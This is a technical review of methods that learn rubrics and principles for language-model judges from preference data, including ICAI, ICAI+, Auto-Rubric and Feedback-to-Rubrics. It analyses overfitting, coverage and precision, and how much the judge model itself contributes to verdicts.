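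When labels are used to choose principles, some worthless ones will also do well by chance. If a principle is relevant to seven pairs and its votes are coin flips, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting at least six right. Among 100 such principles, about six would look excellent. The more candidates a method tests on the same small set of pairs, the more of these it will find.

### Choosing criteria that correct each other

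Ranking principles one at a time can also fill a list with near-duplicates, since a rewording of the best principle will score almost as well as the original. Clifford and colleagues instead judge each principle by how much it improves the list as a whole. They collect each principle's vote on every training pair. The list's choice for a pair is the majority vote of its principles, ignoring any that don't apply. Starting from an empty list, they repeatedly add the principle that most increases the share of training pairs the majority vote gets right, until the list has 30 principles.

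A principle's usefulness depends on the others in the group. If three principles each get four out of five pairs right but fail on different pairs, a majority vote among them gets all five right. Three wordings of a single principle would still fail on the same pair.

On AlpacaEval, Clifford and colleagues ranked a set of principles by correct minus incorrect votes, as ICAI does, and five of the top ten were slightly different wordings of a rule to include specific examples or details. The greedy method chose a more varied ten from the same set, including rules about numerical limits and about when metaphors help. Unlike the coding rate, this method uses the labels to get variety, because it chooses principles that correct mistakes the others make.

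But the variety did not improve accuracy on new pairs. The comparison below uses majority voting and averages results over three datasets and six language models. The "refined" principles come from ICAI+, a version of the algorithm that discards weak candidates early and rewrites middling ones using examples where they fail.

| Principles | Selection | Training (%) | Test (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
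| Original | Greedy | 70.5 | 61.5 | 9.0 |
| Original | Individual ranking | 66.8 | 62.7 | 4.1 |
| Refined | Greedy | 70.8 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| Refined | Individual ranking | 69.4 | 65.9 | 3.5 |

With the original principles, greedy selection gained 3.7 points on the training pairs and lost 1.2 on the test pairs. The test difference is within the margin of error of about two points, so the safe reading is that greedy selection bought fidelity without any gain in applicability. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it may be slightly overfitting. (Their main results give marginally different greedy figures, 69.5% and 60.7% for the original principles, but the gap is about as wide.)

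One of their configurations shows how the overfitting happens. With DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected principles each applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). The median principle was right every time it applied. The average precision of the selected principles fell from 88% on the training pairs to 59% on the test pairs, where at least half of them hardly ever applied. One of the AlpacaEval lists had "Includes more specific hashtags" among its first ten principles. A rule like this can correct one or two training verdicts and then not apply to new prompts. The greedy procedure has no equivalent of ICAI's 10% floor, which would have removed most of these principles.

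The refined principles narrowed the gap from 9.0 to 5.0 points and raised test accuracy by 4.3 points. Switching between greedy and individual selection changed test accuracy by less, so the quality of the candidates seems to matter more here than the selection rule.

How the list was chosen mattered even less when a language model read it and gave the verdict. With the original principles, the model was right on 64.5% of test pairs using the greedy list and 64.1% using the ranked one. With the refined principles, the figures were 66.0% and 66.4%. A judge that reads the whole list can ignore a rule about hashtags when there are none, but it can also fall back on its own preferences. These figures therefore don't show that the two lists are equally good.

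Clifford and colleagues also varied the length of the list. With refined principles, accuracy under majority voting improved little after 20 to 30 entries. On Chatbot Arena it declined, because the added principles were weaker and outvoted better ones. This is better evidence for short lists than a flat coding rate, because it measures agreement with people's choices. But the vote still got about a third of the test pairs wrong, and adding more principles from the same pool didn't help, so the result doesn't show that 30 criteria capture what people want.

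### Rewriting the list under headings

Both versions of ICAI give the judge principles in the wording that the model tested. *Auto-Rubric* adds a step in which a language model merges the selected criteria into at most five headings, each with a few more detailed points beneath it. The judge sees only this new text, not the criteria that passed the check.

The instructions for this step require headings that are independent of one another and don't conflict. In the revised version of the paper, the model receives only the criteria, without the prompts, responses or labels they came from. The instructions also require that the overall judgment "remains aligned and consistent", but the model has no data to check this against. The published algorithm then returns the rewritten list immediately, without having a judge apply it to the 70 pairs.

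Merging can change what a criterion means. Suppose the selected criteria include "keeps condolence messages short" and "explains the conditions for a tax deduction in full". A model might merge them into "is concise but comprehensive", which doesn't specify how long either kind of response should be. The original criteria led to correct verdicts on their own pairs, but the merged one might not. A different merger, "fits its length and tone to the occasion", would improve on both originals. Without a check, nobody would know whether a merger had made the criteria better or worse.

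*Auto-Rubric* does compare several formats on the benchmarks:

| Format of the list | RewardBench2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No special structure | 81.14 | 87.41 |
| General criteria with optional ones | 80.01 | 86.28 |
| Headings only | 80.77 | 87.59 |
| Headings with detailed points | 82.27 | 88.11 |

The full format beats the unstructured list by 1.13 points on RewardBench2 and 0.70 on RM-Bench, so the rewriting doesn't appear to do harm on average and may help a little. Compared with using no criteria, the headings alone provide 5.22 of the 6.72 points that the full list gains on RewardBench2, and 1.92 of the 2.44 on RM-Bench. Five general sentences such as "prioritize clarity, conciseness, and structured organization" are therefore enough to get more than three quarters of the benefit, and the detail that the method extracted from individual pairs adds the rest.

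Benchmark scores can't replace a check on the training pairs, because a rewritten list could score well on RewardBench2 as a general-purpose rubric while no longer reproducing the HelpSteer3 annotators' choices. The paper removes each heading from the finished list in turn and measures the drop in accuracy, which ranges from 3.68 to 7.09 points. This test uses labels and is useful for finding redundant headings, but it covers only the rewritten text, so it can't show what the rewriting lost.

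The missing check would take only 140 verdicts, with the judge run on all 70 pairs using the selected criteria and again using the rewritten list. The difference in accuracy would show how much fidelity the rewriting lost, and the second accuracy would be the finished list's training accuracy. If the rewritten list did worse, the model could try again, though repeated attempts would need separate pairs because a list could pass by luck. Clifford and colleagues already do something similar with single principles in ICAI+, where each rewritten principle goes back among the candidates and has to pass the same tests. In their comparison of ten-principle lists, the rewritten principles predicted people's choices better than those that had only passed the filter.

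## How general a criterion should be

A merged criterion such as "is concise but comprehensive" applies to every prompt but almost never decides which response is better. Separate rules for condolence messages and tax questions can decide this for their own kinds of prompt, but neither helps with a cover letter. Anyone compiling a short list of criteria has to choose how general to make each one, so it helps to measure what more general wording gains and loses.

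### Coverage, precision and contribution

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, the revised version of *Auto-Rubric*, use three measures, all taken on held-out pairs. Write $e_R^{(i)}$ for the judge's verdict on pair $i$ under the list $R$, which can be correct, incorrect or a tie. For a criterion $r$ and $N$ test pairs,

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[e_{\{r\}}^{(i)}\neq\text{tie}\big],$$

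$$\mathrm{Precision}(r)=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[e_{\{r\}}^{(i)}=\text{correct}\big]}{\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[e_{\{r\}}^{(i)}\neq\text{tie}\big]},$$

$$\mathrm{Contribution}(r)=\mathrm{Acc}(R)-\mathrm{Acc}(R\setminus\{r\}).$$

For coverage and precision, the judge uses the criterion alone. Contribution is the accuracy lost when the criterion is removed from the full list, so it depends on what else the list contains. If a list has two wordings of one rule, removing either one barely changes accuracy, so both get a contribution near zero however good the rule is.

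These are the results for the five headings learned from HelpSteer3:

| Heading | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and Structured Presentation | 97.92 | 65.07 | 7.09 |
| Comprehensive and Coherent Coverage | 97.16 | 65.92 | 4.78 |
| Factual Accuracy and Consistency | 91.91 | 62.78 | 4.42 |
| Compliance with Requirements | 85.90 | 59.16 | 3.72 |
| Narrative and Context Fidelity | 71.91 | 68.24 | 3.68 |

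The results only weakly support the trade-off Xie and colleagues see between general headings, which nearly always apply, and specialised ones, which are more often right. The narrative heading has the highest precision, but by just 2.3 points. Among the other four, the headings with lower coverage also have lower precision, the opposite of what a trade-off would produce.

A heading that applies to 72% of pairs isn't very specialised either. One of the checks beneath it, matching the audience's expectations, could apply to almost any answer, even though the heading's title suggests fiction and role-play. In one of the paper's cases, the judge used the heading to assess whether an Indonesian recipe kept authentic details, such as sweet soy sauce instead of plain soy sauce. So the judge can apply a general heading to a new prompt if it has the relevant knowledge, in this case of Indonesian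 cooking.

A more basic problem is that the coverage figures conflict with the published judging prompt, which forbids ties and so should give every heading a coverage of 100%. The paper doesn't explain the ties. On some benchmarks the judge votes several times on each pair, but split votes would be too rare to explain the 28% of ties for the narrative heading. Even if each vote were a fair coin flip, ten votes would split five to five only 24.6% of the time. Judging each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and counting any disagreement as a tie could produce that many. Alternatively, the analysis may have used a different prompt.

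If ties mark pairs on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts, low coverage in the table indicates ambiguous wording rather than narrow scope. Precision would then look better than it should, because it excludes the pairs that were hardest to judge.

Even when a prompt allows the answer "not applicable", its wording affects coverage. Clifford and colleagues tell their model to be decisive, to abstain only if a rule can't apply to either text, and to choose the text that fits better when unsure. A prompt that let the model abstain more freely would lower every criterion's coverage and probably raise its precision. Coverage figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

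### What a count of votes misses

The ranking that Findeis and colleagues use, correct votes minus incorrect votes, combines coverage and precision in one number. If a criterion has coverage $c$ and precision $p$, then out of every 100 pairs it is right on $100cp$ and wrong on $100c(1-p)$. The difference is

$$100\,c\,(2p-1).$$

The clarity heading gets about 29.5 net correct votes per 100 pairs, and the narrative heading gets 26.2. If the judge flipped a coin on every tie, each criterion alone would beat 50% accuracy by half its net votes per 100 pairs, in percentage points.

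A rule for condolence messages, such as "leaves out advice that nobody asked for", might apply to 5% of pairs and be right on 95% of those. Its score would be only 4.5, the same as that of a criterion that applied to every pair and was right 52.25% of the time. The two would rank equally, and a list of five or ten entries would include neither, even though the first is nearly always right on a rare kind of prompt and the second is barely better than a coin flip everywhere.

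Dropping the rule may hardly affect overall accuracy. Suppose the rest of the list gets 65% of pairs right, both overall and on condolence messages. Adding the rule and letting it decide whenever it applies would raise accuracy on condolence messages to 95%, but would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. A random test set of 400 pairs would contain about 20 pairs of condolence messages, and the rule would correct about six of them. A developer could easily mistake this change for noise, but for people writing condolence messages, errors would fall from about one in three to one in twenty.

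The rule adds more if the general criteria are misleading on these prompts. A list that rewards thorough coverage may get only 20% of the condolence pairs right, because it favours the long message with advice about sleep. The rule would then add 3.75 points overall, slightly more than the narrative heading's 3.68, although the narrative heading has almost six times as many net votes. Unlike net votes, contribution takes into account what the rest of the list gets wrong.

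If each criterion has one vote, three general criteria that favour the long message will outvote the rule even if it stays on the list. The rule needs priority on the prompts it was written for. Clifford and colleagues tried letting the applicable principle with the highest training precision decide each pair, but this did no better on new pairs than a majority vote.

One likely reason is that the precision of a rare rule is hard to estimate. With the 65 training pairs that Findeis and colleagues used, a rule that covers 5% of them applies to about three, and a worthless rule has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. This is a reason to drop rare rules when data is scarce. Collecting another 50 pairs about condolence messages would solve the problem for one rule, but a developer has to know in advance that these prompts matter.

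### Too narrow or too vague

Clifford and colleagues found that plain ICAI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, often produces principles that are either too specific or too general. Some almost never apply. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often involve social and ethical questions, the selected principles included "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures" and "includes practical cashflow management advice". Others, such as "uses clearer and more direct language", apply to nearly everything but leave the judge to decide what they mean.

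The way the method writes principles helps explain both kinds. A model that sees one pair can describe a detail of the preferred response or praise it in general terms. The instructions ask for principles that apply to other situations, but the model has no other prompts to check them against.

General criteria that a model writes without seeing any responses can be worse than no criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with criteria it wrote from the prompt alone. They treat a criterion as too broad if more than two of eight sample responses satisfy it, and have a model split it into finer ones. Splitting works when criteria are written afresh for each prompt, but it would soon make a fixed list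 too long.

### Rewriting principles from their mistakes

ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues' remedy, changes how the pool of candidate principles is built. As in ICAI, a model proposes principles from individual pairs. Another model call then applies each principle to a sample of up to 100 training pairs, and the procedure updates that principle's coverage and precision after every pair.

The method drops weak candidate principles early. Depending on the run, a principle must apply to at least 2% of the sample after 50 pairs, or 4% after 20. In most runs, its precision must also stay at or above 55% once it has produced more than four votes. Principles with a precision of 65% or more pass unchanged.

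The procedure sends principles that fall between the thresholds back to the model for rewriting. The model receives the principle, some pairs on which the principle gave the wrong verdict and some on which it gave the right one. The model must correct the wrong verdicts without changing the right ones, and it may add conditions or exceptions. The procedure then applies the same thresholds to the new version, and it continues until it has 50 principles.

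A rule that rarely applies but is usually right when it does is more likely to survive this procedure than a ranking by net votes. The procedure checks coverage and precision separately, so the rule for condolence messages, with 5% coverage and 95% precision, would meet both thresholds. ICAI's 10% floor would have removed it. The early checks are rough, though. If votes are independent, a principle that is right 70% of the time has about a one in six chance of being eliminated for getting at most two of its first five votes right.

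The procedure uses about 2,000 model calls to write principles, far more than ICAI. But it uses about 5,000 calls to collect votes, half as many as ICAI, partly because it keeps 50 principles instead of 100.

The published results cover 18 combinations of dataset and model. Averaging their figures for the 30 principles on each final list gives this comparison:

| Method | Coverage, training (%) | Coverage, test (%) | Precision, training (%) | Precision, test (%) |
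|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAI | 14.1 | 16.6 | 71.5 | 59.6 |
| ICAI+ | 51.3 | 50.3 | 65.9 | 62.4 |

The ICAI principles look more precise than the ICAI+ principles on the training pairs. But their precision drops by about 12 points on new pairs, while the precision of the ICAI+ principles drops by less than 4 and ends up higher. Breadth probably helps because it makes a principle's precision easier to estimate. A principle that votes on half of 520 training pairs has 260 chances to be wrong, so luck has little effect on its score. In a typical ICAI list, half of the principles voted on about 5% of the pairs or fewer.

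The early filter is more likely than the rewriting to have made coverage more than triple, since the filter removes principles that hardly ever apply. The rewriting prompt asks the model to "specialize" each principle, and adding an exception should narrow a principle or leave its coverage unchanged. Rewriting probably helped accuracy, as the earlier comparison of rewritten and merely filtered principles suggests.

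The improvement in single principles didn't carry over fully to the lists. When a model read the whole list, accuracy on new pairs rose by only about one point. Clifford and colleagues conclude that coverage and precision are useful but incomplete measures once principles are reasonably good. In an extreme case, DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, each ICAI+ principle covered only 9% of the test pairs on average, with an average precision of 55%, yet a majority vote among the principles got 75% of the pairs right. That was the best majority-vote result in the study, though the test had just 128 pairs. Averages across principles can mislead because they give a principle that voted twice the same weight as one that voted 50 times.

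### Exceptions that help and exceptions that don't

Many of the ICAI+ principles include an exception. Eight of the ten AlpacaEval principles that Clifford and colleagues ranked highest by net votes contain the word "unless". Four of these exceptions depend on what the user asked for. For example, one principle favours concrete examples "unless brevity is requested or explanation is purely conceptual". A judge can check this kind of exception against the prompt, and it would help with both the condolence message and the tax question.

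The other four exceptions depend on the quality of the response. One principle favours specific examples or details "unless they are incomplete, misleading, or lack sufficient context". Misleading details are unwanted on any prompt, so this exception doesn't help the judge decide when details are wanted. A principle in another of their lists favours accurate instructions unless correctness is the main focus, in which case the judge should "prioritize accuracy", which the principle already favours.

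Exceptions that depend on the user's request also require the judge to see that request. The published voting prompt has slots for the two samples and the principles but no separate slot for the user's prompt. Unless the samples include that prompt, the judge has to infer from the answers whether the user wanted brevity.

### Criteria with conditions

Instead of choosing between narrow and vague wording, a rubric can make a criterion conditional by adding an exception for certain requests. "Is under 80 words" could become "for personal messages, is under 80 words; do not use for requests for information". The criterion stays precise, but the judge no longer applies it to tax questions.

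Such a condition improves a criterion's net votes when the criterion is wrong more often than right on the pairs the condition excludes. Suppose 20 of every 100 pairs involve personal messages, and the word limit is right on 90% of those but on only 45% of the other 80. Without the condition, the word limit gains 16 net votes on personal messages and loses 8 on the other pairs, for a total of 8. With the condition, its total is 16, although its coverage drops from 100% to 20%.

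But if the word limit is right on 52% of the other pairs, the version without the condition scores 19.2 and ranks higher. The increase comes from 80 votes that are barely more accurate than chance, some of which may overrule better criteria. A method that ranks by net votes will therefore add conditions only where the unrestricted rule does worse than chance.

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, build conditions into every criterion. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Sakana AI, learn from reviewers' comments on particular passages of a text instead of from preference pairs. Each criterion has four parts, which one of their criteria for reviewing research proposals illustrates:

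- **When it applies:** the passage makes a specific factual claim, or refers to existing studies, without a citation or concrete example.
- **What to say:** point out the missing reference.
- **Where it stops:** do not use it for general introductory statements or for phrasing that is merely unclear.
- **Examples:** passages from the training texts, each with the reviewer's comment.

A model first writes a set of such criteria from all the training comments. Given a passage and the criteria, it then predicts the reviewer's comment and records which criteria it used. A judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the prediction matches the real comment in content. The model uses the results for each passage to revise the criteria. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best on a separate set of texts.

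The record of which criteria the model used makes it possible to correct what each criterion covers. If the model complained about a missing citation where the reviewer had found the wording unclear, Yoshida and colleagues prompt it to narrow the citation criterion and strengthen the one about wording. The model should repair existing criteria before adding new ones, and it should abstract from the details of a case "only as much as needed for reuse on new cases".

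One run on research proposals began with five criteria and ended with nine. The new ones covered misplaced content, unclear wording, literature reviews that only list papers, and praise. The criterion about broad research questions still refers to "a bachelor's thesis", which is what the training proposals were for. That wording suits other bachelor's proposals, but a judge might not apply the criterion to a doctoral one. Examples can also be wrong for their criterion. The first example under the citation criterion is a reviewer's complaint that the text had wandered off its topic, and it remained in the final version.

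### Does the conditional form help?

Yoshida and colleagues tested the criteria on new texts in nine tasks. The scores below are averages out of 10. In the retrieval column, the model received the three most similar training comments instead of a rubric.

| Task | No rubric | Retrieval | Initial rubric | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
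| Medical chat | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Biology | 0.56 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | 1.76 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.18 | 4.76 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Education | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.96 | 3.95 |
| Health | 1.82 | 2.75 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| Materials | 1.79 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Average | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The initial rubric accounts for 1.76 points of the average 2.03-point gain, and the ten rounds of revision add the remaining 0.27. Written criteria also did better than similar past comments, which is some evidence that the model had learned something more reusable than the comments.

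Most of the average gain comes from the six tasks at the bottom of the table, which improved by an average of 2.74 points. In these tasks, a language model wrote the "reviewer's" comments from a single fixed rubric for each field, so there was a rubric to recover. The gains were smaller on research proposals (0.42) and essays (0.73), where real reviewers wrote the comments. The test set for research proposals had only three texts with 43 comments, and its scores varied enough between runs that the 0.42 gain could be chance.

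In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the criteria, predicted the comments and judged the predictions, so the scores might favour its own phrasing. When DeepSeek v4 Pro or GPT-5.4 did the writing instead on three of the tasks, rubrics still raised the average score, from about 2.1 to between 3.5 and 3.7. Gemini remained the judge, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that its scores still need checking against human ratings.

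None of these comparisons isolates the effect of writing criteria as conditions. Even the initial rubric had conditions, boundaries and examples, so its advantage over no rubric could come from any of them or from having written criteria at all. Deleting the boundaries from the finished rubrics and scoring the same 620 test comments again would help to separate these effects. Conditions should also help a model decide whether a passage needs a comment. The experiment doesn't test this, because the model was always given the passage the reviewer had commented on and only had to choose the right concern.

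For the six tasks with a fixed rubric, the researchers also had a judge compare the learned rubric with the original. Over the rounds of revision, the average score for covering the original's criteria rose from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10, while the average score for avoiding extra criteria fell from 7.99 to 7.80. Coverage improved most in health, from 3.00 to 6.80. In cybersecurity and education, the revised rubrics matched the originals less well overall because they had gained extra criteria.

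In biology, the final rubric scored a perfect 10 on both counts, but the comments the model wrote with it scored only 2.75. Apparently the rubric contained the right criteria, but the model often couldn't tell which one the reviewer would raise about a given passage. The same criteria were more useful for a task that didn't require choosing among them. After a model revised poor biology drafts over three rounds, the drafts satisfied 4.95 more items of the original rubric if the model had the learned rubric, and 3.87 more if it had no rubric.

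## What the judge contributes

The biology results suggest that a rubric set yields a verdict only after a judge interprets each criterion for the responses at hand and decides which matters more when two conflict. When the verdict on a new prompt is right, the judge is therefore partly responsible. The size of the judge's contribution affects whether the rubric set will work with another judge, or on prompts for which the judge has little relevant knowledge.

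### Finding, voting and combining

Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. A discoverer reads preference pairs and writes criteria. An annotator applies each criterion to each pair and votes for response A, response B or "not applicable". An executor turns the list of criteria or the annotator's votes into a verdict. In ICAI, the executor is usually a language model that reads the whole list and both responses, then names a winner without showing how it weighed the criteria.

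Suppose a list contains "fits its length and tone to the occasion" and "offers practical help". In the condolence example, the first criterion favours the short message and the second favours the long one with advice about sleep. The list doesn't rank the two criteria, so an executor could count how many favour each message and get a tie, follow whichever criterion has been right more often, or let a model decide.

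Clifford and colleagues compared executors across their 18 combinations of dataset and model. With the original ICAI principles, a language model reading the list chose the same response as a majority vote among the principles on 73.4% of test pairs. With the refined ICAI+ principles, the figure was 78.4%. Someone who counted the original principles' votes would therefore mispredict the model's verdict on about a quarter of the pairs, which is a serious problem for calling the list an explanation of the verdicts.

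We can calculate how much the model's extra judgment was worth from the accuracy figures. When the model and the majority vote disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the annotator. With the original principles, the model was right on 64.5% of pairs and the vote on 60.7%, and they disagreed on 26.6%. So on 15.2% of all pairs the model was right and the vote wrong, and on 11.4% the vote was right and the model wrong, which means the model was right in 57% of the disagreements. With the refined principles, the same calculation gives 52%, hardly better than chance.

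Some of the disagreement comes from how the majority vote handles ties. If the votes are equal, it picks response A, which is arbitrary because the responses are in no meaningful order. Ties are probably fairly common with the original principles, since many of them apply to very few pairs. The refined principles apply more widely, so fewer ties could explain part of the rise to 78.4%, even if the refined wording is no clearer.

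The language model might also be using only the votes but weighing them differently. Clifford and colleagues tried several other explicit rules, including LightGBM, which learns to combine votes using many small decision trees. With the original principles, LightGBM was right on 61.3% of test pairs, about the same as a plain majority. The explicit rules agreed with one another on 74% to 84% of pairs but with the language model on only 67% to 73%, which suggests that the model uses information that isn't in the votes. This isn't conclusive, because LightGBM was trained to predict the annotators' choices. Training it to predict the model's verdicts would show more directly how far the votes determine them.

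Judges may even combine criteria in a way that their instructions forbid. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* describes a test with five yes-or-no criteria in which the judge had to decline to choose if the criteria conflicted. Judges sometimes named a winner anyway. In all 577 cases where they named the same winner in both response orders, they chose the response that met more criteria, thereby applying a rule of their own that every criterion counts equally.

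*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's vote on one criterion for the same response can change depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. This complicates the contribution measure, because deleting a criterion removes its vote and may also change the judge's votes on the remaining criteria.

### Do two models read a criterion alike?

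To test the annotator's role separately, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six models vote with them. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they favoured the same response only 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. (The paper's summary of its contributions gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables give 72.2%.) When one model voted twice with the same principles, its votes agreed 80.5% of the time.

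The last figure is fairly low, since two coin flips would agree 50% of the time. A model that reverses about one vote in five on a second reading isn't applying the principle consistently. A majority vote over 30 principles should cancel some of this random variation, but it can't correct a consistent difference in how two models interpret the same words.

A rough calculation separates the two. Assume that each model has a settled reading of every principle on every pair and departs from it at random. Two models with the same reading would then agree 80.5% of the time, and two with opposite readings 19.5%. If $d$ is the share of votes on which the settled readings are opposite,

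$$0.805(1-d) + 0.195d = 0.722,$$

which gives $d \approx 0.14$. On these assumptions, a change of model changes the meaning of about one vote in seven. A list can't fully explain a set of verdicts if one needs to know which model read it.

The differences are concentrated in the weaker models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another on about 79% of votes with the original principles and 80% with the refined ones, close to the 80.5% average for a model agreeing with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67%. The margins of error for individual pairs are wide, often more than ten points, and a strong model may agree with itself more often than average. Still, capable judges probably interpret a principle more similarly than the average agreement between models suggests.

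Two models can learn different principles and still be about equally accurate as judges. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each learn a list of principles from PRISM and then judge with it. DeepSeek's first ten principles included understanding the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving detailed cleaning steps. On new pairs, DeepSeek was 65.7% accurate and GPT-4o-mini was 66.0% accurate.

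This may be the Rashomon effect again, with different lists fitting the same data equally well. Alternatively, both lists may have had little effect, with the two models relying mostly on similar preferences of their own. Measuring the models' accuracy with no list would help distinguish these explanations.

### From "strict compliance" to a C++ return type

The same question arises when a general list works in a specialised field. Xie and colleagues learned their Auto-Rubric headings from general conversation, but found modest gains on mathematics and code. They attribute these gains to "semantic mapping", in which the judge translates a general heading into whatever check the new field requires.

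In one of their cases, a user asked for a C++ function that returns a pair of values, but the function in the response returned a list of decimal numbers (`vector<float>`). The judge missed the error without a rubric, but when given the heading about strict compliance, it treated the return type as a requirement and penalised the response. In a mathematics case, the judge used the heading about factual accuracy to criticise a solution for rounding too early, although the final answer was approximately correct.

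The text under these headings contains very little of what the judge needed. The compliance heading covers things like format, length, the number of items and required keywords. The accuracy heading covers names, numbers, dates and consistency. Neither mentions return types or rounding. The judge had to know that a C++ function's caller relies on it to return a particular type, recognise that `vector<float>` wasn't that type, and count this as a compliance failure. In the mathematics case, it had to know that rounding an intermediate result can spoil the final one, and decide that this mattered here.

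The heading may still have been useful as a reminder to compare the answer with the requirements. People often forget to check a rule they know, and a reminder could help a model as it helps them. In that case the rubric directs the judge's attention to what needs checking, and the judge relies on its own knowledge to check it. This would explain how five general headings can help in fields they don't mention.

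Two selected cases can't show that the heading made the difference. The judge is partly random and judged each pair only once on this benchmark, so it might have caught the C++ error on a second attempt without the heading. A fairer test would repeat the judgment many times under three conditions: with no rubric, with the heading, and with a plain instruction to check the answer carefully. If the plain instruction worked as well as the heading, the learning process would have contributed very little in this case.

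### Reversing the labels

The judge is a language model already trained to prefer accurate, helpful answers, so it tends to favour the same response as the list. This makes it hard to tell from ordinary preference data how much the list contributes. Findeis and colleagues make this point about AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o did slightly worse with a learned list than without one. They therefore reversed every label, so that the response people had rejected counted as the preferred one and a judge that ignored the list would do badly.

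Each of six runs used a different random split, with 65 reversed pairs for learning a list and 65 others for testing it. GPT-4o matched the reversed labels on 27% of the unseen pairs without a list and on 66% with one. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. Only the list gave GPT-4o a basis for favouring the rejected responses, so the list must have caused these increases.

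GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, which GPT-4o had written. The lists may still have influenced it, since a judge that followed only its usual preferences would probably have scored below 50%. But the result shows that whether a list can override a judge's preferences depends heavily on the judge. Findeis and colleagues also gave the best-performing list to Anthropic's Claude models, which followed it better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, though with some loss in performance.

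The experiment shows that a list of criteria can reverse a judge's verdicts, but the 66% doesn't show that the list carries detailed information about what the annotators wanted. If GPT-4o matches the reversed labels 27% of the time, it matches the original ones about 73% of the time. It could therefore score about 73% on the reversed data by perfectly following the single instruction "choose the worse response", while still using its own idea of quality in reverse.

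Data on which the judge has no preference would better show what the list contributes. Findeis and colleagues built a small example from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Knowing what makes a good answer doesn't help here, so any consistent success has to come from the list. The learned lists often came close to the original rules, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with them than without them. However, they used only 30 pairs and tested the judge on the same pairs that had produced the list. The rules were also much simpler than most human preferences.

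Reversed labels also make a poor list of principles easier to detect. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the steps that test principles against the labels and drop the bad ones, their judges no longer beat chance on reversed labels. With ordinary labels, a judge can do well with a poor list by following its own preferences, and the answers that Auto-Rubric's benchmarks count as correct are mostly ones a good judge would prefer anyway. Learning a list from reversed HelpSteer3 labels would be an easy way to find out how much of the information in the preference data Auto-Rubric keeps when it compresses the data into a list.

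Removing duplicate principles slightly worsened results on the reversed AlpacaEval data. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating a principle helps a judge follow it when it conflicts with the judge's default preferences. A list for such a judge might therefore need repetition that would be unnecessary for a judge whose defaults already match the principles.

These results come from 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models generally follow instructions more reliably and would probably come closer to 73%, but the experiment didn't include them.

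### Reversing the criterion

A more recent experiment reverses the criterion instead of the labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The judge decides whether a single response meets a single criterion. For 1,000 conversations, a model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, while the response stayed the same. If the judge was following the criterion, its verdict should have changed. It changed for only 16.8% of responses written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

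The judge failed 82.4% of the Gemma responses on both the original criterion and its reverse, and passed only 0.8% on both. This imbalance suggests that the judge tends to fail responses, not just that it barely reads its rubric. Some of the double failures may be correct, though. If the criterion is "advises the patient to go to hospital" and its reverse is "advises the patient not to go to hospital", a response that never mentions hospitals fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the opposite meaning, but that doesn't rule out such cases.

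Their other experiment avoids the problem by keeping the criterion and changing the response. A model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs, where coin flips would average 25%. From the published counts, about 60% of its individual verdicts were right. Errors in the written answers may account for some of the failures, but this judge clearly couldn't apply the criteria reliably. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and the criteria weren't learned from preferences, so the result is better evidence about weak judges than about learned lists.

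Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response. Its raw accuracy on Gemma's responses was 82.6%, but the judge failed most of them, and always guessing the more common verdict would be right 89.4% of the time on the main HealthBench set. Balanced accuracy is more informative because it averages the success rates on passes and failures, so guessing the same verdict every time scores 50%. The classifier scored between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses.

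This can happen even when the judge takes the responses into account, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most responses will fail "names the correct starting dose of a specific drug" and pass "is polite", and a classifier can learn this from the criterion's wording. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this explanation and ran the reversal experiments because of it. The problem also applies mainly to judges that assess one response at a time. If a judge compares two responses in random order, the text of "is under 80 words" contains no clue about whether the winner is A or B.

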